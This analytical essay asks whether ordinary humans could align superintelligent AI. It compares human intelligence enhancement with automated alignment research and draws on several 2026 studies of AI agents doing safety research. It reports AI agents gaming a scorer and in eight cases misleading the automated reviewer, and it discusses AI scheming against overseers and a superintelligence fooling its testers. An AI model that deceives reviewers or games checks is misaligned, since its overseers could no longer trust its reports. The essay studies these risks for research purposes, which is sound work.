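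An expert who held both of those median views would put the chance of general AI by 2050 at about 40%, and so the chance that people conceived in 2027 could start work before general AI arrives at about 60%. But the institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress. The institute's definition of general AI is also demanding, and a system could become dangerous before it could do every office job.

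TsviBT thinks there is a substantial chance that general AI will take long enough for genetic methods to help. He adds that earlier amplification is useful even if nobody knows when general AI will arrive. For example, if general AI has a 1% chance of arriving in 2059, having enhanced researchers ready at the start of that year instead of the end adds one percentage point to the chance that they come first. But someone who expects general AI by 2032 would think the benefit very small.

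### How long would a halt have to last?

*If Anyone Builds It* treats amplification as a plan for after AI companies have stopped. It says that making people smarter than Einstein would not solve the problem of a breakthrough that might come in 2028 or 2032, and that amplification can't "run alongside AI development". Even people much smarter than Einstein probably could not design a safe superintelligence under the time pressure of an arms race.

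The length of the halt depends on when general AI would otherwise arrive. In this table, the enhanced researchers have 20 years to solve the problem, an arbitrary figure within the "years or decades" that Yudkowsky and Soares think they would need.

| Source of enhanced researchers | They start work | Halt if general AI was due in 2032 | Halt if general AI was due in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection in 2027 | 2050 | 38 years | 20 years |
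| Strong genetic method ready in 2036 | 2059 | 47 years | 29 years |
| Two cautious generations | 2076 | 64 years | 46 years |

The top row is the least useful, because embryo selection alone would produce few people with the ability Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. The other rows imply halts of roughly 30 to 65 years. Amplification might still shorten the necessary halt, as in the earlier examples, but only if ordinary researchers would take even longer.

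In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for an "extra year or two" in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators inside AI companies and agreements on the pace of progress. Two years might make a real difference to those plans, but it would make almost none to amplification, because a child conceived at the start of a two-year pause would be only about 15 months old when it ended.

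A halt of several decades would also have to last through many changes of government, while computer chips and algorithms might keep improving. Human cloning is a partly encouraging precedent. Scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997 and of monkeys in 2018, but nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby. However, cloning a person is much less profitable than building AI, and one secret success would not endanger everyone.

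Many of the governments that banned human cloning have also banned or tightly restricted editing embryos for pregnancy. Governments cautious enough to stop AI for 40 years might also block the human enhancement that the pause was meant to make time for.

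## Could AI systems supply the missing intelligence instead?

Waiting for enhanced researchers would require halting AI development for several decades. Many AI developers and alignment researchers hope to have AI systems do the alignment research instead. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call this a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence but doubt that it is safe.

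Even if unaided humans are not smart enough to build friendly AI, they would need to be enhanced only if nothing else could safely supply the missing intelligence. If the impossibility claim covers people who use AI, its supporters would have to show that unenhanced people can build neither a friendly AI nor a safe AI researcher that could build one for them.

### Starting with a safe AI researcher

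The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a detailed case for trying in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He wants people to aim first for an AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP", a term from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. MVP is business jargon for "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use.

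Carlsmith reasons that this AI would be no harder to build than a friendly superintelligence, and that people might manage to build it even if they couldn't build a friendly superintelligence on their own. They could then use its help to build one. He points out that hardly anyone imagines humans building superintelligence directly. People imagine AI gradually taking over capabilities research, and he thinks it natural to ask whether AI could take over alignment research too.

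His other reason is that if AI systems start doing capabilities research while alignment research still depends on scarce, slow humans, the humans will probably run out of time.

He thinks there is "a real shot" at success, on three conditions. People must be able to evaluate the AI's research. They must prevent the AI from scheming, which means secretly working against them to gain power, or get good research out of it even if it schemes. They must also provide enough time, data, computing power and staff. He considers failure on any of these worryingly plausible.

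Carlsmith treats enhanced humans as a fallback. He accepts that people may not be smart enough to build even the AI that would do the research, or that no amount of research at the level of top humans would be enough. The world would then have to give up on building superintelligence or find more capable humans. He supports careful work on enhancement but worries that it would need a longer pause than the world could manage. Even in that case, he thinks AI could help by producing evidence of the danger, which might persuade governments to halt development, or by speeding up work on brain emulation.

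### Judging research you could not have done

The first condition is the hardest to meet if the AI does work that its human judges could not have done. Carlsmith describes two ways to judge such work. One is to check the work itself, as a physicist can check the arguments in a string theory textbook. The other is to ask who produced it and whether they are competent and honest, as someone who doesn't know physics can do with the same textbook. Most real judgements combine the two, and the second matters more as the work gets harder to follow.

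He also sorts research by how people can check it:

| Kind of research | How people check it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a number | See whether the number improved | Reducing how often a model cheats |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether auditors can find a model's hidden goal |
| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Judging a safety plan that nobody can test yet |

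Carlsmith thinks humanity has a good record with the first two kinds and a much weaker one with the third, which includes philosophy and predictions about the distant future. The kinds differ in how people can check the work, not in how much insight it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science here because other people could test its predictions.

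He expects that building a safe superintelligence will require a lot of conceptual research, but he is cautiously optimistic that building a safe AI researcher would not require major conceptual advances. If so, people could first automate the experimental work, then use the automated experiments to find better ways of judging the conceptual work.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one commenter described a problem with relying on checks. A researcher can usually confirm that a paper lacks an important idea once an AI names it, but can't confirm an AI's claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that capabilities research has the same problem, since an AI asked for something better than the Transformer might also fail to suggest its best idea. That is true, but a missed flaw in a safety plan could be fatal, while a missed improvement only delays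 a developer.

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that the plan could fail even if the AI systems are not scheming. They call a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear standard for success, and they think alignment research has more fuzzy tasks than capabilities research. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval. On fuzzy tasks where human judgement is unreliable, that training favours work that looks right, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones reviewers miss. An AI may also make mistakes that no human would, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model being tested that it is in a test.

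More research might not help, as the earlier example shows. Of the team's 100 designs, 5 would work, and its checks passed 90% of working designs and 20% of faulty ones, so a design it approved had a 19% chance of working. If an AI produced 1,000 designs of the same quality, the team would approve 45 working designs and 190 faulty ones, and the chance would still be 19%. If the AI had also learned to make faulty designs more convincing, so that 40% of them passed, the chance would fall to 11%. But if half the AI's designs worked, 82% of the approved designs would work even with the original checks. The proposal therefore needs either good checks or an AI that is very good at research, and without good checks it is hard to know whether the AI is that good.

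Combining the evidence is another fuzzy task. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous system 10% of the time. All three will miss it one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if they all miss the same systems. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to have more shared errors than human research, because copies of a model have the same training.

They imagine a plan in which each generation of AI helps assess the next. If each assessment had an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system, the chance of getting through ten generations safely would be about 60%.

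### Is an AI that could help already too dangerous?

In chapter 11 of *If Anyone Builds It*, "An Alchemy, Not a Science", Yudkowsky and Soares discuss whether people can direct AI to solve the alignment problem. The book's website gives two main reasons why they can't. The first is that an AI able to solve a deep problem that has defeated the best human researchers would have to be smart enough to be dangerous. The second is that there is no "ground truth", a set of known right answers, to train the AI on or check it against. A chess program can learn from who won each game, but nobody has a collection of correctly aligned superintelligences to use as training examples.

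In the book they add that an AI of merely human ability could not solve the problem either, and that an honest one would say so. They think the idea appeals to AI researchers because people who don't feel able to solve a problem themselves naturally turn to AI.

Their first objection depends on whether AI becomes able to solve alignment before it becomes able to take over. Carlsmith expects that any AI able to take control from humans could also do alignment research at the level of top experts, partly because it would eventually have to align its own successors. There would then probably be a period when AI was good enough at this research but could not yet take over. One commenter disagreed, arguing that a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's abilities would be better at seizing power than at alignment research. Carlsmith agreed that this could happen but did not think it was the most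 likely case.

Even if Carlsmith is right about the order, AI researchers at the level of top humans would be enough only if more work at that level can solve the problem. People disagreed about this in the argument over windmills and space shuttles. AI makes the disagreement more pressing because it could supply far more of that work. A thousand copies of an AI researcher, each thinking ten times as fast as a human, would do 10,000 researcher-years of thinking in a year. At that speed, Muehlhauser's 50 to 150 years of theory would take 5 to 15 years if the researchers didn't have to wait for experiments.

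If ordinary researchers lack only time, AI could provide it, and the time-limited claim would be much weaker. But if the solution needs an idea that nobody at the level of top humans could have, more copies of an AI at that level would not help. People would then need an AI smarter than any human, and Yudkowsky and Soares's objection would apply in full.

### Would an enhanced team's answer be easier to trust?

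Yudkowsky and Soares think enhanced humans avoid both objections. Enhanced people would also be smart enough to be dangerous, but they would start with ordinary human motives, so nobody would have to train good motives into them. They would also recognise a real solution when they had one, so they would rely less on learning from a set of right answers.

Outsiders would still find an enhanced team's answer hard to check. Carlsmith doubts that a large group of average online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if someone divided it into small tasks. A government of ordinary people would be in a similar position if people with IQs of 200 handed it a design for a superintelligence, and it would mostly have to judge the team instead of the design.

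Carlsmith notes that we often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research, and that similar evidence about an AI may be harder to get. That favours the enhanced team to some extent. But honesty isn't enough, since most alchemists were presumably honest and still wrong. The government would also need to know that the team was right when it felt sure, and that kind of self-knowledge is equally untested in enhanced people and in AIs.

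The two approaches could also work together. If a halt gave enhanced people time to arrive, they might judge research done by AI systems better than anyone alive now could, even if they could not have produced it themselves.

### AI researchers on problems with a score

Two studies from 2026 tested how well AI does this kind of research, on very different problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery, power seeking and giving in to users who try to get around a model's safety rules. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

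Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small language model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests, and the agents could see one another's results before trying again. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model. The program also disqualified any method that clearly made the small model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

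The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the humans received $150 an hour. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

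Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, because the humans could not see how their ideas performed and then improve them. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck would have raised it somewhat. The scoring was also harsh on first attempts, since a method scored zero unless it improved on every test. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero. The fairest conclusion is that AI agents can test and refine many more ideas than people can, at a small fraction of the cost.

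The agents mostly improved on known methods. On flattery, 98% of their attempts used one approach from earlier research. When Chen and colleagues made some agents submit only ideas that an AI judge considered new, the winning methods did as well or better on the main tests. In a separate set of simulated conversations, the new method did much better on power seeking but worse on flattery.

In an early study, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training examples for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet. After about 60 hours, the unfinished model scored 65% on a test of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. This partly supports the hope that each AI can help align a stronger one. But the test covered only the ten failures, and Sonnet was working directly to improve the score.

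Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts and excluded those 39. In most of them, the agent reran the same method hoping for a better score by luck, but in eight, the agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer about what it was doing.

All of this belongs in the first row of Carlsmith's table, because humans had already decided what counted as failure and how to measure it. Chen and colleagues say that the results may not carry over to open-ended research, and that agents can't work on a failure nobody has learned to test for. The argument over friendly AI is mostly about such failures, which might appear only in a system too powerful to test safely.

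### AI researchers on open questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something closer to the disputed kind of work, using the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, a topic close to alignment. The other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data.

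Agents running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of AI use and computing power for experiments for each question. They knew the question but not what the human researchers had found. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

Both papers failed. One received 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, the lowest possible score. The agents did nearly all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas were similar to the original authors'. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half their AI budget unspent.

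The agents also had AI reviewers, whose criticisms were often the same as the human experts'. In more than a dozen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of looking for a better approach. They did better than the alchemists in that they had good reason to think they had not succeeded, and they reported it. But both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether the AI reviewer would have rejected good ones too.

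A second run of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar result. Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. NeurIPS rejects most papers humans submit, too. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, and the result could soon change.

The two studies suggest that AI is already useful where a score shows what works, but still much weaker at deciding which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. The second ability matters more if friendly AI is idea-bound. Neither study tested whether AI can solve a problem beyond the best humans, since human researchers had already made progress on both open questions and all ten failures.

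AI developers make larger claims about work inside their own companies. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page technical report on its models doesn't mention this. Even if the figure is accurate, time saved on training a model is weak evidence of who had the important ideas.

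### Would AI speed up capabilities research more?

If AI speeds up both alignment and capabilities research, the balance between them matters as much as it does with human amplification. The difference in feedback that TsviBT described for human researchers is also relevant to AI. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the AI Security Institute's alignment team, suggests that alignment may lack tasks whose results people can safely use as feedback.

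A commenter on Carlsmith's essay made a similar point about whole fields. The commenter thought capabilities research might be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people worked on automating the latter, because companies can ultimately measure progress in capabilities by revenue and can try again after a failure. Carlsmith agreed that this was "very possible".

On the other hand, Carlsmith thinks alignment experiments often need less computing power than capabilities experiments. He also expects companies to work hard on getting AI to do fuzzy tasks well, because they want it to design products and cure diseases, and some of what they learn should help alignment.

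A commenter on *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* expected long tasks to slow capabilities research more than alignment research. Once AI systems can do anything that takes a few hours, the commenter argued, developers will have to test them on tasks that take months to improve them further, while much alignment research can continue with short tasks. Chen and colleagues are less hopeful. Some of the harder alignment failures may appear only when an AI has been working for days, so they worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities.

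In the worked example from the discussion of relative speed-up, friendly AI needed 60 idea-bound years and 10 years of other work, and general AI needed 10 and 20. Suppose people can check by experiment the results of only 20 of friendly AI's 60 idea-bound years, but all 10 of general AI's. Suppose also that AI makes the checkable thinking ten times as fast, halves the time for other work, and doesn't speed up the rest. General AI then takes 11 years instead of 30, and friendly AI takes 47 instead of 70. The gap shrinks only from 40 years to 36, and the deadline is 19 years closer.

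Nearly all of the remaining 47 years would be spent on thinking that nobody can check by experiment. If enhanced people could do that thinking twice as fast, friendly AI would take 27 years. Enhanced people might therefore be most useful for the work that AI does least well, but they could not begin it for decades.

Carlsmith thinks holding back capabilities research is extremely important even if AI can safely do alignment research. But a two-year pause, though too short to help amplification, would give trustworthy AI systems time to do twenty years of research thinking if they thought ten times as fast as humans.

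## How likely is the impossibility claim compared with the milder ones?

The impossibility claim can't be more likely than the time-limited claim. If unenhanced people could never build friendly AI, they couldn't build it before someone builds unfriendly AI. Anyone who gives the impossibility claim a 30% chance must give the time-limited claim at least 30%, and should normally give it more, because people might also run out of time on a problem they would eventually have solved.

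It is easy to mistakenly judge the impossibility claim more likely than the milder ones. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The forecasters who read about Poland gave higher probabilities, even though the invasion was an extra condition. The impossibility claim may seem convincing for a similar reason, since it adds an explanation for why researchers would fail, that humans aren't smart enough, which the claim that humans will run out of time leaves open.

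### What if amplification isn't enough?

The impossibility claim doesn't by itself imply the relative speed-up claim. Friendly AI might be impossible for everyone, or it might need more intelligence than any amplification could provide. In either case, amplification would bring general AI closer but not friendly AI.

The impossibility claim implies the relative speed-up claim only if people can achieve enough amplification to build friendly AI. In that case, amplification changes the date of friendly AI from never to some year, which is a bigger change than any number of years it could take off the wait for general AI. The reliability claim needs the same premise. If the impossibility claim is true, unenhanced researchers who think they have a working friendly AI are always wrong, so enhanced researchers are more reliable if they are ever right.

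Suppose someone gives the impossibility claim a 20% chance and thinks that, if it is true, there is an even chance that attainable amplification would be enough. The chance of both is then 10%, so they must give the relative speed-up and reliability claims at least 10% each. Someone else could consistently give the impossibility claim 90% and the relative speed-up claim only 5% if they thought that almost certainly nobody could build friendly AI, even with amplification.

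### "It would help, but we could manage without it"

Someone who holds a milder view may mean both that amplification would help and that people could build Friendly AI without it.

If alignment is impossible without smarter humans, and they would solve it, then smarter humans would help. The claim that they would help is therefore at least as likely as that stronger claim. But some people hold a more specific view, that smarter humans would help but ordinary people would eventually succeed without them. That view contradicts the impossibility claim, so we need evidence about alignment to judge which of the two is more likely.

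People often estimate the difficulty of alignment on a scale drawn by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Its five marks are trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible. Unenhanced people built steam engines and landed on the Moon, so someone who places alignment at either of those marks thinks such people could also build friendly AI, given time and money.

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that there was not much evidence to rule out alignment being as hard as the Apollo program. He was somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, though he thought it could be close.

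*How hard a problem is alignment?*, an essay from early 2026, places alignment between the steam engine and Apollo in difficulty. It compares what each field had achieved after a similar amount of work, using rough estimates that its author got from AI systems. By these estimates, alignment has had between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years of work. Rocketry reached those totals between 1945 and 1954, when rockets could fly about 200 miles before they crashed, and the author thinks alignment is somewhat further along than that. Steam safety engineers had made more progress than alignment has for the same effort.

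The author guesses that alignment research is 10–20% finished. This would be strong evidence against the impossibility claim if the remaining work were like the work so far, but it may include a much harder problem that researchers can't yet see. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet.

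None of these estimates directly addresses the impossibility claim, because the "impossible" mark covers both problems that nobody could solve and problems that only enhanced people could. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* describes the top of its own scale as cases where alignment is probably impossible "in practice, if not in principle". That could equally describe a problem that enhanced people would solve or one that they wouldn't.

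### Why evidence of impossibility is hard to get

One success by an unenhanced team would disprove the impossibility claim, and failed methods cannot prove it while others remain untried.

Taken literally, "never" is also extremely strong, because with unlimited time people could write out every possible computer program of a given length, and one of them might be a friendly AI. This is impractical, because there are about 10³⁰¹ possible programs of just 1,000 bits, and people would have to recognise the right one without running the wrong ones. The claim is more interesting if "never" means something like thousands of years of ordinary research.

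History doesn't help much either. Many people thought powered flight was impossible until engineers achieved it. Mathematicians tried for about two thousand years to find a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with only a straightedge and compass, until Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no such method exists. Flight turned out to be merely hard and the angle problem impossible for everyone, but we have no example of a problem that only enhanced people could ever solve, because there have been no enhanced people.

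A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* argued that an extra 20 or 30 IQ points might make a significant difference, comparing humans to a computer language that is only just Turing complete and "still a Turing tarpit". Such a language can express any calculation a computer can do, but even simple programs are very hard to write in it. If the comparison is right, ordinary people could eventually reach any answer that smarter people could, which supports the time-limited claim and counts against the impossibility claim. The physicist David Deutsch has argued more directly that humans can understand anything that can be explained. Nobody knows whether understanding is enough like calculation for this to be true. For example, a student can check every line of a long proof without seeing why it works or how anyone thought of it.

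Continued failure would make the impossibility claim more likely, but only slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that we start with a 10% credence that unenhanced people cannot solve the problem and a 90% credence that it is merely hard, meaning that they have a 50% chance of solving it in any century of serious work.

| Years of failure | Credence that it is impossible |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 25 | 12% |
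| 100 | 18% |
| 200 | 31% |
| 500 | 78% |

Twenty-five years of failure, about as long as people have worked on friendly AI, raise the credence in impossibility by less than two percentage points. If "hard" instead means a 50% chance of success in a thousand years, 500 years of failure raise it only from 10% to 14%.

### Would people have to outwit a superintelligence?

One reason to think alignment might be impossible for us is that we would have to control something much smarter than ourselves. If that meant outwitting it, we would lose. *How hard a problem is alignment?* accepts that we would lose such a contest, but doubts that shaping an AI's motives requires methods the AI can't understand.

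The author uses himself as an example. He knows evolution gave him drives that make him want a family, and he has a fair idea of how hormones such as oxytocin produce them. Understanding these drives hasn't stopped them from motivating him. He thinks he could probably have found ways to resist them, but he didn't want to. He suggests that a much smarter being might accept its motives in the same way, and that people should make sure an AI has good motives before it becomes powerful instead of trying to control a hostile one afterwards.

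This is a good answer to the view that a superintelligence must escape any motives given to it by less intelligent designers. It is less helpful on how to give a superintelligence the right motives. Evolution had billions of years and many failed attempts, and the author admits that it made him care about things that usually lead to descendants, not about having as many descendants as possible. He thinks people can and must do better than evolution. He also says that testing his simple approach on a superintelligence would be dangerous, because the superintelligence might fool the people testing it.

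### What would make the impossibility claim more likely?

A proof that some approach can't work would make the impossibility claim a little more likely, but it would rule out only the approaches it covered. Mathematicians, for example, still try new strategies for P versus NP even though others have been proved unable to settle it. A proof that no approach could produce friendly AI would make the impossibility claim certain, but it would also remove the reason for amplification, because enhanced people couldn't produce friendly AI either.

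The evidence that would matter most to supporters of amplification would be about the limits of ordinary minds. For example, someone might show that any solution depends on a single idea that is too complicated for an ordinary person to hold in mind and can't be broken into smaller parts. It is hard to imagine how anyone could show this without already having the solution.

A long failure by the most capable people would be more practical evidence, but only if they had worked on the right problems, with plenty of money and no rush to beat unfriendly AI. Otherwise, we could blame the circumstances. If progress depended almost entirely on a few exceptional researchers, and they then got stuck for generations, we would have more reason to suspect a limit than if researchers of all abilities kept making slow progress.

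The best evidence might be a solution found by enhanced people. If ordinary researchers studied it for decades and still couldn't follow it, they probably could never have found it. If they could follow it after a year's study, the case for impossibility would be much weaker, though they might still never have thought of it themselves. Yudkowsky's imagined textbook from the future, full of simple ideas that work, would leave the same doubt.

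### How much of the case depends on the extreme claim?

An unlikely claim can still matter a great deal if amplification would make a big difference were the claim true. This table uses invented numbers and divides the possibilities into three cases, according to how hard it is for unenhanced people to build friendly AI in time.

| Difficulty for unenhanced people | Credence | Chance of success without amplification | Chance with amplification | Contribution to the overall gain |
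|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 10% | 0% | 30% | 3 points |
| Hard | 50% | 20% | 40% | 10 points |
| Easy | 40% | 80% | 82% | 0.8 points |

The last column is the credence multiplied by the increase in the chance of success. Amplification raises the overall chance of success from 42% to 55.8%, a gain of 13.8 percentage points. The impossible case contributes 3 of those points, about a fifth, although it has only a tenth of the credence. The hard case contributes nearly three-quarters.

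If someone rejected the impossibility claim and moved all of its 10% probability to the hard case, the overall gain would fall only from 13.8 points to 12.8. They would still have almost as much reason to support amplification.

The result changes a good deal if amplification is less useful in the hard case. Suppose it raises the chance of success there from 20% to only 25%, perhaps because the main difficulty is getting companies and governments to cooperate. The hard case then contributes 2.5 points instead of 10, and the overall gain falls to 6.3. The impossible case still contributes 3, so nearly half of the gain now depends on the impossibility claim.

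The impossibility claim also matters more when people have to choose between smarter researchers and more time. Suppose a long halt without amplification would help as much as amplification in the hard and easy cases, but not at all in the impossible case. The halt would raise the overall chance of success by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 13.8 for amplification. The 3-point difference would come entirely from the impossible case, in which ordinary people could never succeed, however long the halt lasted.

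### Where the main writers stand

None of the main writers on amplification has clearly argued for the full impossibility claim. This table summarises their positions as far as their writings make them clear.

| | Impossibility | Time-limited | Relative speed-up | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei Dai | Came close in 2011, then set a limit of 100 years | Thinks it likely | Makes no clear argument for it | Partly accepts it |
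| Muehlhauser | Doubts it | Leaves it open | Leans against it if everyone has access | Unsure |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Leave it open | Accept it | Don't rely on it | Accept it |
| TsviBT | States it loosely but doesn't argue for it | Accepts it | Accepts it | Comes close to it |

Wei Dai was mainly choosing a strategy in 2011. As an example, he said there would be little point in trying to build AI first if friendly AI were known to need at least ten people with IQs of 200, but he didn't claim that it did. He also thought friendly AI would probably not come fast enough, because unfriendly AI looked significantly easier.

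Wei Dai has since become more worried about philosophy. In recent comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that the vast majority of people seem to lack both the "hardware" (raw mental capacity) and the "software" (a reasonable philosophical tradition) to reflect well on their values. This seems to support the impossibility claim, since people who can't work out what they should value may be unable to give an AI good goals.

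But he also wants to pause AI immediately and use the time to work on metaphilosophy, the study of how people can make progress in philosophy. Asking unenhanced people to do this would make little sense if he were sure they would fail. When another participant described his preferred plan as a pause together with human enhancement, he replied without disputing it. This fits someone who thinks unenhanced people have a chance but would rather not depend on them.

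Muehlhauser is the clearest opponent of the impossibility claim, but his estimate of 50 to 150 years assumed no race against unfriendly AI, so he didn't reject the time-limited claim. He was also unsure about the milder claims, because he had doubts about faster economic growth and about whether very high IQs bring more rationality. So people can reject the impossibility claim without accepting the milder ones.

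Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on the reliability claim. *If Anyone Builds It* doesn't make clear whether ordinary people could never solve alignment or would only be very unlikely to solve it on the first critical try. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hope that enhanced researchers could win a race against the rest of the AI industry, so they don't need the relative speed-up claim. That claim would still follow if enhanced people could solve alignment and ordinary people never could.

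TsviBT argues in detail only for the milder claims. *FAQ Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help* calls strong amplification "among the best ways" to reduce the danger from AI, which allows for other ways. In his proposal for funding amplification, TsviBT says he thinks, but is not sure, that it would reduce the risk. He puts a pause first, and adds that in the long run people would still need some way out of the danger.

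In his first essay on existential risk, TsviBT lists several things that nobody knows how to do because nobody has had the right ideas, including making an aligned AGI, persuading nearly everyone not to build AGI for a hundred years, and curing cancer. He may be right that missing ideas are the obstacle, and smarter people might achieve all of these sooner. But hardly anyone thinks the lack of a cure for cancer means that ordinary scientists could never find one.
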